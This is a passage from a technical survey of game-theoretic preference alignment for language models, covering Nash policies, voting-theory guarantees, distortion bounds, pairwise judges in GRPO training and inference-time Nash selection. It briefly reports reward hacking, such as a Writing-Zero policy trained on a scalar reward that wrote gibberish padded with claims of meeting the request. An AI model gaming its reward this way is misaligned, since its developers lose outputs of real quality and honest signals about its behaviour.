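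Another approach is to choose a policy that does well even if the judge is wrong. In a robust game, the true preferences can be anything within some distance of the estimate, and the policy maximises its worst-case win rate. If each probability in the running example could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the ordinary Nash policy, with weights of 0.429, 0.143 and 0.429 on A, B and C, is guaranteed to win only 41.4 per cent of comparisons. Weights of 0.462, 0.154 and 0.385 raise the guarantee only to 43.8 per cent, because optimising for the worst case adds no information about the true preferences.

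In May 2026, researchers proposed using risk-sensitive games for alignment, in which it matters how much results vary around the average. A policy that wins 60 per cent of comparisons on every prompt has the same average win rate as one that wins 90 per cent on half the prompts and 30 per cent on the rest, but a risk-averse developer would choose the first. Work on robust Nash alignment followed in October 2026. Its experiments used a Bradley–Terry judge, so they can't show whether robustness helps when the judge's errors create or hide a cycle.

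## Whether the Nash policy is the right target (from 2025)

Even with a perfect preference model and an exact solver, it would still be unclear whether a language model should follow the Nash policy when people disagree. Several groups studied this question in 2025 using voting theory. Their results support the Nash policy as a way to combine pairwise votes, but give less support to the claim that it respects diverse preferences.

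### The case from voting theory

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all their pairwise choices, red wins 7 times, blue 6 times and green twice, so a reward fitted to these choices puts red first. The Nash policy always answers blue, which beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. A reward fitted without green also puts blue first, so the reward's ordering of red and blue depends on whether green is an option, even though nobody ranks green first.

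They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population, using a single prompt that asks for a favourite colour. PPO with a reward model almost always answered red when there were three colours and blue when there were two. SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, answered blue in both cases. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while PPO settled on green, an arbitrary choice. The experiment confirms the theory for one-word answers, but ordinary use of a language model is very different.

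Another argument for the lottery is that adding an exact copy of one answer doesn't change the probabilities of the others. In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8 and C beats A with probability 0.6, so the Nash policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. If we add a copy of C, A and B keep their probabilities, and C and its copy share the remaining 3/7. With a reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs, the copy changes the ranking. The average win rates become 0.525 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.45 for C, so B replaces A at the top because C, the answer B beats most easily, now appears twice.

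The lottery also stays the same when groups that agree on it merge. Suppose a second group of raters has a weaker version of the same cycle, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.55. Its Nash policy is again 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7, and so is the Nash policy of the two groups combined. A policy's win rate in the merged population is a weighted average of its win rates in the two groups, so a policy that wins at least half the time in each group also does so overall.

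The Borda count passes the merging test but fails the duplicates test. Brandl and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule passes both, and that the maximal lottery is the only randomised rule that does, under mild technical conditions. Their duplicates test is stricter than the example above. It covers any set of variants that every voter ranks next to one another, and it requires the rule to divide probability among them as it would if they were the only options.

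These guarantees have limits for language, where most duplicates are paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery no matter how close it is to the original. Suppose a paraphrase of A does exactly as well as A against B and C, but raters prefer it to A 50.1 per cent of the time. The paraphrase gets A's entire 3/7 probability, and A gets nothing. That is harmless here, since the two texts give the same answer. It matters more when two different answers are exactly tied, because a paraphrase of one can take all the probability by doing very slightly better against the other.

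Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that the lottery satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense. Removing an option that the lottery never selects leaves it unchanged. But removing C from the running example changes the Nash policy from answering A three times as often as B to always answering A.

### Three types of rater

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy can fit diverse preferences better than the policy with the highest reward. Their example is the divided population from the first section, with three answers, here called X, Y and Z. Each of the three types of rater cares about only one pair of answers and chooses at random within the other two pairs.

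| type | share of raters | preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | Y over X |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | X over Z |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | Z over Y |

If ε is 1/30, the shares are 30, 35 and 35 per cent. Y beats X 65 per cent of the time, because Y gets all the votes of type 1 and half of everyone else's. By the same calculation, X beats Z and Z beats Y 67.5 per cent of the time each. X has the highest average win rate, by less than one percentage point, so the policy that maximises the fitted reward always answers X. The Nash policy answers X, Y and Z with probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent.

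If type 1 grows to 40 per cent and the other two shrink to 30 per cent each, the reward-maximising policy switches from always answering X to always answering Y. The Nash policy moves only to 30, 30 and 40 per cent.

The Nash policy does shift smoothly, but in an odd direction. Type 1 prefers Y to X, yet as this group grows, Y becomes less likely and Z, about which type 1 has no opinion, becomes more likely. An answer's weight in a three-way cycle depends on the contest between the other two, so in this example each answer's probability equals the share of the type that is indifferent to it. Reward maximisation at least moves towards what the growing group wants. The example is good evidence that the Nash policy is stable and varied, but it doesn't show that groups get influence in proportion to their size.

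With only two answers, preferences can't form a cycle, so if 51 per cent of people prefer one answer, the Nash policy gives it every time. Brandl and colleagues contrast this with random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and uses that voter's favourite, so it would give one answer 51 per cent of the time and the other 49 per cent.

A KL penalty stops the Nash policy from always giving the majority's answer. With a uniform π_ref, the regularised policy gives the answer that 51 per cent of people prefer with probability 0.525 at τ = 0.1 and 0.777 at τ = 0.008. How often it gives the minority's answer depends on τ and π_ref as well as on how many people prefer that answer.

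### How often a majority winner exists

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows when the Nash policy keeps minority answers without a regularization penalty. If there are no ties, the policy always gives one response if and only if that response beats every other. Otherwise, it mixes at least three responses.

Preferences can contain a cycle without making the Nash policy a mixture of responses. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. A reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs would also rank the fourth response first.

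Liu and colleagues then ask how likely cycles and majority winners are if m raters each rank n responses at random. They begin with "impartial culture", a standard assumption in voting theory under which every ranking is equally likely. With at least three raters, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so a cycle is almost certain when there are many responses. The probability that one response beats all the others shrinks roughly like

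n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is about 1/√n for three raters and about 1/n for any even number of raters.

They prove similar results for the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds as the number of responses grows, and the constants now depend on these bounds and on the number of raters.

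Cycles are much less common with few responses. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle.

They conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences. This depends on holding the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows. In the Luce model, the probability that a rater puts y above y' is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry model. With enough raters, the vote shares approach these probabilities, and the cycles disappear if the weights differ. The cycles therefore come from sampling a small panel, and a preference model that accurately predicted the whole population's choices would contain none. Showing that reward models fail for large populations would require a different model of disagreement,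 such as one in which groups have opposing rankings.

Simulated elections also suggest that majority winners are common when there are few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations that Brandt and Seedig published in 2014, with 15 voters and a model of preferences that political scientists often use. A majority winner existed in 98 per cent of cases with three options and 59 per cent with 50. The same researchers found that maximal lotteries use fewer than four options on average, even with 30 to choose from. If preferences between language-model responses resemble the simulated ones, the Nash policy will often give a single answer and seldom spread its probability widely.

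### Strength of preference and average welfare

A vote also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose 51 of 100 people rate answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 49 rate A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average rating, 0.745 against 0.306. But if everyone always picks the answer they rate higher, A wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the Nash policy always answers A.

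Noisy choices can carry some of the missing information, because people who hardly care choose almost at random. Suppose a person prefers y to y' with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y'))), where u is that person's rating, or utility, and κ sets how reliably their choices follow it. At κ = 4.6, a person choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1 per cent of the time. In the example, A then wins only about 32 per cent of comparisons, and the Nash policy answers B.

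In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this model to measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They divide the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach by the trained policy's average utility. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, so a distortion of 1 means that it never loses any average utility.

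No method that has only one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion of 1, even with unlimited data. Suppose one special response has a utility of 1 for about 19 per cent of people and 0 for everyone else. The remaining 81 per cent give every other response a utility of 0.1, while the minority gives them 0. At κ = 4.6, the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every comparison splits evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, but the comparisons don't distinguish it. With many responses, a method will almost certainly miss it and get an average utility lower by a factor of about 2.3.

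By making the majority's utility smaller still and adjusting the sizes of the groups, Gölz and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the distortion of any such method:

D = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

The Nash policy's distortion is never higher than D, and no method can give a better worst-case guarantee from the same information. At κ = 4.6, D is about 2.34, so the Nash policy always reaches at least about 43 per cent of the best average utility.

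The proof for the Nash policy relies on the shape of the logistic function. Its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and κ is s = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ. For any person and any two responses, this gives

σ(κ(u(y) − u(y'))) − 1/2 ≤ κ · [u(y)/4 − s · u(y')]

We now average both sides over people, with the Nash policy writing y and the policy with the highest average utility writing y'. The left side becomes the Nash policy's win rate minus one half, which can't be negative. The right side therefore can't be negative either, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4s times that of the best policy. The distortion is at most 1/(4s), which equals D.

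Reward-based training has weaker guarantees, and the KL constraint makes the difference much larger:

| method | no KL constraint | with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | exactly D | exactly D |
| RLHF and DPO | at most D², and at least about κ when κ is large | can grow exponentially with κ |

Here, the constraint is a limit on KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the comparison is with the best policy within the same limit. In a small example of how this constraint can hurt RLHF, 95 per cent of people give responses D, E and F utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1, while the other 5 per cent like only E, with a utility of 1. F makes up 98 per cent of the comparison data, and D and E 1 per cent each. At κ = 4.6, E beats F in 5.9 per cent of comparisons and D beats F in 5.1 per cent. Because almost all the data are comparisons with F, E gets a higher reward than D, although D beats E about 70 per cent of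 the time.

This would do no harm if the policy could answer F, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose π_ref almost never writes F and splits its probability between D and E, and the constraint lets the policy shift probability only between those two. RLHF then chooses E, whose average utility is 0.05, over D, whose average utility is 0.21. The Nash policy chooses D because it compares the available policies directly with each other.

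The exponential bound comes from a sequence of examples like this one, and it requires comparison data very different from what π_ref produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses are sampled from π_ref, as they often are. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any κ.

The Nash guarantee also holds under the usual KL penalty, because a penalised solution also solves the constrained problem whose limit equals that solution's own distance from π_ref. The regularised Nash policy therefore gets at least a fraction 1/D of the average utility of any policy that is at least as close to π_ref. The guarantee does not cover policies further away, even if they are better.

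One reason for caution about the whole framework is that it assumes different people's utilities can be measured on the same scale, which preference comparisons alone can't establish. Another is that average utility can be high even when one group gets nothing. Gölz and colleagues ask how to extend their model to fairness, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) continues this line of work.

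### Matching the population's shares

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a different game could give each answer a probability that reflects its support. In the games it studies, the first player receives Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) and the second loses the same amount. ΨPO uses the same payoff against a fixed opponent, whereas the opponent in these games can change.

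Many different payoffs make a game always select the majority winner when one exists. This happens if and only if every probability below one half has a payoff lower than the payoff at one half, and every probability above one half has a payoff at least as high as the payoff at one half. The exact size of a win does not matter, so a preference model can be badly calibrated and still lead to the majority winner, as long as it gets the direction of every majority right and treats a response as tied with itself.

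Smith consistency extends this requirement to cycles. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. In the running example, if we added a fourth response that lost to A, B and C, the Smith set would be A, B and C. A Smith-consistent method uses only responses from this set. For continuous payoffs, this also requires

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

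for every probability t, so that wins and losses balance. Probabilities and log-odds both satisfy this condition. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in practical use don't guarantee it, because the two probabilities they give for a pair need not add up to 1. Averaging a judge's predictions over both orders of the responses, as described earlier, fixes this.

Preference matching is a much stricter requirement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the target is

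π\*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y'))

so two answers with 51 and 49 per cent support would appear 51 and 49 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff of a natural kind achieves this for every possible target. They assume that a response always gets the same payoff against itself, and that the payoff for two different responses is a fixed smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, this ratio is just what a pairwise preference reveals. The target must also be the only equilibrium, which excludes games where every policy does equally well.

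The restriction to pairwise information matters because matching becomes possible when the payoff can also depend on n, the number of possible responses. If the payoff is −π\*(y')/π\*(y) for different responses and n − 1 for identical ones, a player who uses π\* gets zero whatever the opponent does. But nobody knows a useful value of n for free text.

Adding a penalty also avoids the theorem, which covers only games without one. In the log-odds game under Bradley–Terry, with τ = 1 and a uniform π_ref, each player's payoff is its own average reward minus its penalty, plus terms it can't influence. The equilibrium is therefore proportional to exp(r(y)), as preference matching requires. But the opponent no longer affects the best reply, so this is just RLHF with a particular penalty. Shi and colleagues themselves note that an earlier method achieves preference matching by slightly modifying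 the RLHF objective, so a scalar reward does better than the game on this criterion.

Matching raters' preferences may not be the right goal for every question. If 30 per cent of raters choose the wrong answer to a factual question with two possible answers, a matching policy gives the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. The Nash policy and a reward-maximising policy would both always give the right one. Matching makes more sense for questions of taste or opinion, but developers can't tell from a preference model which questions those are.

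### The case for a scalar reward

Scalar rewards are practical because they are simple to train, check and reuse. They also keep some information that the win rate discards. When one Bradley–Terry model describes every rater, the gaps between rewards measure strength of preference, and the policy can accept a small loss on some prompts for a large gain on others.

The main reply is that a pooled reward no longer has this meaning when people differ. Gölz and colleagues describe it as the utility of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. As the D, E and F example shows, this user can rank responses differently from the real average. Halpern and colleagues explain that better fitting can't solve this problem because the logistic function isn't linear, so two populations can produce identical vote shares even when a different response has the higher average utility in each. A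 preference model also lacks this information, so neither approach can reliably maximise average welfare.

A second defence is that majority rule isn't always fair. In the colour example, all five people rank red first or second, while two rank blue last. Red, which the reward favours, is then a reasonable compromise, and choosing blue, as the Nash policy does, ignores those two people. Supporters of the Nash policy can answer that the compromise depends on green being an option. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants from a vote. Including green shows that blue's opponents dislike it more than red's opponents dislike red, at least by rank. Adding copies of green would show nothing more, but could still change the result in other examples.

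Scalar rewards also give a consistent ordering, whereas a lottery may give different answers to two people who ask the same question. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would object to choosing a president by lottery, but think randomisation is more acceptable for small, frequent decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch, because the results even out over time. Language models answer a huge number of questions, so this argument works well for the population as a whole, but less well for a person who asks an important question once and has to act on the answer. But a reward's consistent ordering can hide disagreement, and when preferences form an evenly balanced cycle, small errors in training decide which answer everyone gets.

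A consistent ordering doesn't guarantee sensible rewards, either. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a reward linear in a fixed set of features can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other, because the same few parameters must also fit all the other comparisons. An exact maximal lottery gives no probability to a response if there is another that everyone prefers to it. But a learned preference model also has limited capacity, so its Nash policy isn't guaranteed this protection.

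Collecting more information from each rater may help more than changing the rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of rater types, but one is not. Developers could then optimise average utility or a measure that gives more weight to people who are badly served. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel. Developers can also give up on finding a single policy and instead train several reward models for different groups, show users more than one answer, or adapt the model to each user. One risk of personalisation is that a model that always fits its user's views may reinforce them.

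## Pairwise judges in large-scale training and at sampling time (from 2025)

In 2025, several developers of large models adopted pairwise judges for a practical reason: they needed rewards for writing tasks. Preference cycles and fairness were not the motivation. Much of their training was by then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible for a short story. For writing, the developers had a judge compare the model's responses with one another and turned the results into rewards. In September 2026, researchers proposed using a pairwise judge without any training, to solve a small preference game each time a model answers.

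### From comparisons to advantages

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. For every prompt, the policy writes a group of G responses, and GRPO measures each one against the rest of its group. In the pairwise version, the reward for response y_i is its win rate within the group:

w_i = (number of other responses that y_i beats) / (G − 1)

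Swamy and colleagues had already used this kind of reward in SPO. GRPO turns it into an advantage by subtracting the group's average, which is one half because every comparison has one winner and one loser, and dividing by the group's standard deviation s:

A_i = (w_i − 1/2) / s

The policy then maximises the average over the group of

ρ_i · A_i − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where ρ_i = π(y_i) / π_old(y_i)

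Here π_old is the policy that generated the responses. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also clips ρ_i, so a response stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved a set amount in the direction its advantage favours.

Suppose a judge ranks four responses consistently. The last column shows a cheaper variant, discussed below, in which every response meets only y₂.

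| response | beats | win rate | advantage | advantage against y₂ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | y₂, y₃, y₄ | 1 | 1.34 | 1 |
| y₂ | y₃, y₄ | 0.67 | 0.45 | −1 |
| y₃ | y₄ | 0.33 | −0.45 | −1 |
| y₄ | none | 0 | −1.34 | −1 |

With full win rates, the update pushes y₁ up and y₄ down three times as hard as it pushes y₂ up and y₃ down. If y₃ beat y₁ instead, the first three responses would form a cycle. Each would win two of its three comparisons and get an advantage of 0.58, while y₄ would get −1.73. The update would then push y₄ down and the other three up equally.

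In a large group, w_i approaches P(y_i ≻ π), the chance of beating the current policy. Apart from the division by s, the update is then the self-play gradient for the penalised preference game, and its fixed point is the regularised Nash policy. Dividing by s acts like multiplying τ by s, so the penalty is weaker when the responses are evenly matched. The developers below want a reliable reward rather than this equilibrium, and they add length bonuses, checkable tasks and other terms that change where training ends.

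### Pairwise judges in released models

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance, April 2025) describes a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters. The model learned from a verifier on problems with definite answers and from a pairwise judge on creative writing, translation, role-playing and similar tasks. The judge compares two responses to determine whether one is better, and the probability it assigns to "yes" or "no" becomes the reward.

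ByteDance found that this made training more stable, especially when a run mixed both kinds of task. It suggests that the pairwise judge produces fewer extreme scores than a conventional reward model, so its rewards are closer in scale to the verifier's. ByteDance gives no figures for the effect and doesn't specify how the opposing response is chosen.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used its model K2 to judge K2's own responses. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2, acting as a critic, ranks the responses through pairwise comparisons. The critic follows rubrics, some covering the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some meant to prevent reward hacking, and some written by people for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with results from checkable tasks, hoping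 that better judgment on those tasks would carry over to subjective ones.

K2's training objective is close to one of the self-play losses. For each of K responses from the previous policy π_old, it minimises

(r(y_i) − r̄ − τ log[π(y_i)/π_old(y_i)])²

where r̄ is the group's average reward. If r were the win rate within the group, r̄ would be one half, and this would be the SPPO loss with η = 1/τ, multiplied by a constant. Moonshot doesn't give a formula for turning the critic's ranking into r, so the match may not be exact. The critic also changes throughout training, so the preference game has no fixed payoffs and no fixed equilibrium to approach. As in SPPO, the penalty is for leaving the previous policy, not the starting model. Moonshot relies on other measures to limit drift, including a penalty for responses that exceed a length budget and an extra loss that keeps high-quality examples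 likely.

NVIDIA discloses more about its comparisons. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026), the judge is a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that NVIDIA trained on human preference data. It compares every pair of responses to a prompt, reasoning about the strengths and weaknesses of both, then giving each a helpfulness score and ranking them. NVIDIA combines the scores, adjusts them for length and adds a bonus for good, concise answers. The recipe follows *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an open model with 30 billion parameters, about an eighth the size of its judge.

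### Ablations against scalar rewards

The reports on released models give little evidence of what the pairwise judge adds. Research systems provide better evidence, although most change several things at once.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models for creative writing in Chinese with a judge that writes a critique of two responses before scoring them. To save comparisons, the researchers picked one response from each group at random and compared the others only with it. Responses that beat it got an advantage of 1, and the rest, including the chosen response itself, got −1, as in the last column of the table. Averaged over the choice of opponent, this ranks responses by their win rates within the group, but a single draw may not distinguish them at all. If y₁ were the opponent, for example, all four responses would get −1. The researchers therefore discarded groups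 in which the verdicts were too one-sided.

They also considered using the best response from an earlier round as the opponent, but the policy soon improved beyond it, as it does when trained against a fixed opponent. The table compares their method with GRPO using a scalar reward model, for two starting models. The in-house scores come from a separate scalar reward model that agreed well with human judgments.

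| starting model | training reward | in-house writing test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | scalar | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | pairwise | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| fine-tuned in-house model | scalar | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| fine-tuned in-house model | pairwise | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two tests rank the two rewards differently. Jia and colleagues dismiss the 8.87 as reward hacking, because that model had begun to write gibberish. Its responses also contained an average of 417 characters explaining how well they met the request, against 58 for the pairwise version. Jia and colleagues don't offer this explanation for the fine-tuned model, where the scalar reward is also slightly ahead on WritingBench. In a human evaluation of the fine-tuned models, the pairwise version won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in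 five.

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model, which had far more training data. On the team's two sets of writing preferences, the pairwise judge chose the better response 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 per cent for the scalar model. So accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't determine how well a judge works in training. One possible reason is that the policy exploits a scalar model's weaknesses more easily, but the experiment can't confirm this because both the judge and the algorithm changed.

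The best separation of these factors comes from image generation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained an image model in three ways and scored it on their own benchmark for following prompts, where it started at 61.30:

- Maximising a scalar model's scores raised the result to 63.62.
- Converting the same scores into group win rates raised it to 64.32.
- Using win rates from a pairwise judge raised it to 69.46.

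Wang and colleagues call the relative objective the key stabilising factor, because converting scores into win rates greatly reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark images. But on the benchmark, this conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained over the scalar scores. The other 5.1 points came with the switch to a pairwise judge, which was also a different model from the scalar scorer.

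They attribute the drift to the images in a group getting nearly equal scores, so that dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. Win rates don't avoid this problem. Scores of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81 give the same advantages as the win rates in the four-response example, and so does any consistent ranking of four responses, however close they are in quality. But win rates do limit the influence of an extreme score. If the top score were 0.95 instead of 0.84, the second response's advantage would fall from 0.45 to −0.40, while its win rate would stay the same. This fits ByteDance's explanation of why its own training was stable.

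For general instructions, *Think-RM* (2025) compares a Bradley–Terry reward model with pairwise judges that reason before deciding. With the judges, the length-controlled win rate rose from 27.49 per cent to between 31.6 and 31.9 per cent. The raw win rate rose more, from 33.14 to as high as 47.20 per cent, but the policy with the highest raw win rate also produced the longest answers.

Pairwise judges aren't always better than judges that score each response separately, especially when a detailed rubric is available. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a judge of the second kind with 1.7 billion parameters. On one dataset, its scores put 92.4 per cent of pairs in the same order as GPT-4o. Rubric-RM, a pairwise judge with 4 billion parameters, produced a readable verdict for only 63 per cent of the pairs, and its verdicts matched GPT-4o's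 on about half of those. But the test used a format unfamiliar to Rubric-RM, so the result is weak evidence against pairwise judging in general.

### Tournaments

Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute when each response is a long record of an agent searching the web and using other tools. For tasks such as planning a trip, *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute by running a tournament within each group of responses. Its judge reads the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer, and sees each pair in both orders.

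In the tournament's first phase, the policy writes one response by always choosing the most likely next token, and the judge compares each of the other N − 1 responses with it. The resulting rough ranking sets the seeds for a knockout phase, in which the strongest seed meets the weakest. Without seeding, two of the best responses might meet in the first round. Responses that survive longer rank higher, with ties broken by average score, and the final ranking determines the advantages. The two phases need 2(N − 1) matches, which is 30 for a group of 16, while comparing every pair would need 120.

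Zhang and colleagues report that this method estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing every pair, and that it substantially outperforms standard reinforcement learning on travel planning, research and writing. But a knockout tournament assumes that the responses have a consistent ranking. In the four-response example with a cycle, whichever of y₁, y₂ and y₃ meets y₄ in the first round wins the tournament, so the seeding decides the winner. A tournament ranks responses with few comparisons, but it doesn't approximate the Nash policy when preferences are cyclic.

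### Solving the game for each prompt

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, do look for an equilibrium, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. They start from best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Their replacement, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

- Draw N responses from π_ref.
- Ask the preference model P̂ to compare every pair.
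- Find the Nash policy for the game among these N responses.
- Draw the answer from that policy.

The third step is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly. In the running example, any sample that contains A, B and C, in any number of copies, gives the same lottery as before: 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. So π_ref affects the result only through which answers appear in the sample.

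N limits how far the answers can move from π_ref, even without a KL penalty. A response can be output only if it is one of the N samples, so its probability is at most N times its probability under π_ref. The KL divergence from π_ref is therefore at most log N, or about 4.2 for 64 samples.

The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates, which are faster when N is large. It keeps two policies over the N responses, both uniform at the start:

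π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) · exp(ηP̂(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_{t+1}(y) · exp(ηP̂(y ≻ π_t))

This is ONPO's update applied to a short list of responses instead of a neural network, so it is easy to compute exactly. The algorithm returns the average of all the policies π_t.

The guarantees for both algorithms depend on two quantities. The first, ε, is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from π_ref. The second, C, measures how well π_ref covers the possible responses, and equals one divided by the probability of the least likely one. If N is at least 4C · log(2/ε), then

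duality gap ≤ 3εC for Best-of-Nash, and ≤ 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent

The gap is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds 50 per cent. With ten equally likely responses and ε = 0.01, Best-of-Nash would need 212 samples, and no rival could beat it in more than 65 per cent of comparisons. For whole texts, C is so large that the bounds are uninformative.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They construct a preference model that is wrong about a single pair, so its average error is small when there are many responses. Two sets of true preferences are consistent with that model and its error. One response beats all the others under the first set of preferences but narrowly loses to one of them under the second. An algorithm can't tell the two cases apart, and in at least one of them its gap is at least εC/(2√2).

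### Results without training

In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote 64 responses to each of 100 prompts per dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the selected answer with a reference answer, and draws counted as half a win. Borda best-of-N uses the same pairwise comparisons but picks the response with the highest average win rate.

| dataset | one random response | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda best-of-N |
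|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Selection clearly helps, but solving the game adds little over picking the response with the highest average. With 100 prompts, each figure could have a standard error of up to 5 points, larger than any difference between the last three columns. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8 per cent of the samples they examined, the response with the highest average also beat every other response, so both methods chose it. They argue that this is a property of the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant, since picking the highest average carries no guarantee in the remaining cases. That is true in theory, but the table shows no clear benefit from solving the game in those cases.

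Another test compares Best-of-Nash with reward-based best-of-N. The pairwise judge and the reward model both started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and were trained on the same HelpSteer2 comparisons. With 128 samples per prompt, Best-of-Nash scored 68.0 per cent and best-of-N scored 64.0, compared with 47.0 for a random response. The four-point difference might come from the pairwise judge, the equilibrium or chance.

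On Reddit summaries, Best-of-Nash came close to a version of the same Llama model trained with DPO on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. Comparing the methods on those two datasets would have been unfair to the ones that need no training. However, the DPO model had not been trained specifically for Reddit summaries.

The largest advantage over training was with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on HelpSteer2. Training with Nash-MD-PG raised its score from 34.2 to 41.5 per cent, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 per cent and Nash Mirror Descent reached 52.0. The Nash-MD-PG run made only one pass over the data and used a mixing weight of 0.5, which did no better than ordinary RLHF in the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues. A longer or better-tuned run might have closed some of the gap.

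## Tests of the benchmark gains and of preference cycles (from 2025)

Training on pairwise comparisons usually raises a model's benchmark scores, but most of the experiments also gave the policy fresh samples, a stronger teacher or a better judge, so the gains alone don't show that dropping the scalar reward helped. The theoretical case for dropping it depends on preference cycles. Liu and colleagues show that when majority preferences contain no ties or cycles, some scalar reward agrees with all of them. Since 2025, researchers have begun to test where the gains come from and whether the cycles exist.

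### An independent run of DNO

In DNO's practical version, a teacher model scores several of the policy's answers and one of its own, and the policy trains with the DPO loss on pairs with a clear winner and loser. In 2024, Austin Tsai and four colleagues at the chip-design software company Synopsys rebuilt this procedure from its published description. Their study, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, appeared in November 2026. Their teacher, GPT-4o, answered each of about 64,000 prompts and rated all the candidate answers from 0 to 6. GPT-4o was also the judge on AlpacaEval 2, which compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4o's own.

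| | start | round 1 | round 2 | round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled win rate | 31.71% | 39.01% | 41.57% | 45.32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average characters | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled win rate | 6.77% | 9.94% | 13.62% | 18.44% |
| Mistral 7B, average characters | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |

Both models improved a lot, so DNO's gains aren't limited to the model that Rosset and colleagues started from. The trained Llama model scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 41.40 per cent on the same test. Llama's score against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, rose from 49.64 to 70.18 per cent and Mistral's from 18.40 to 38.20, although Mistral stopped improving after the second round.

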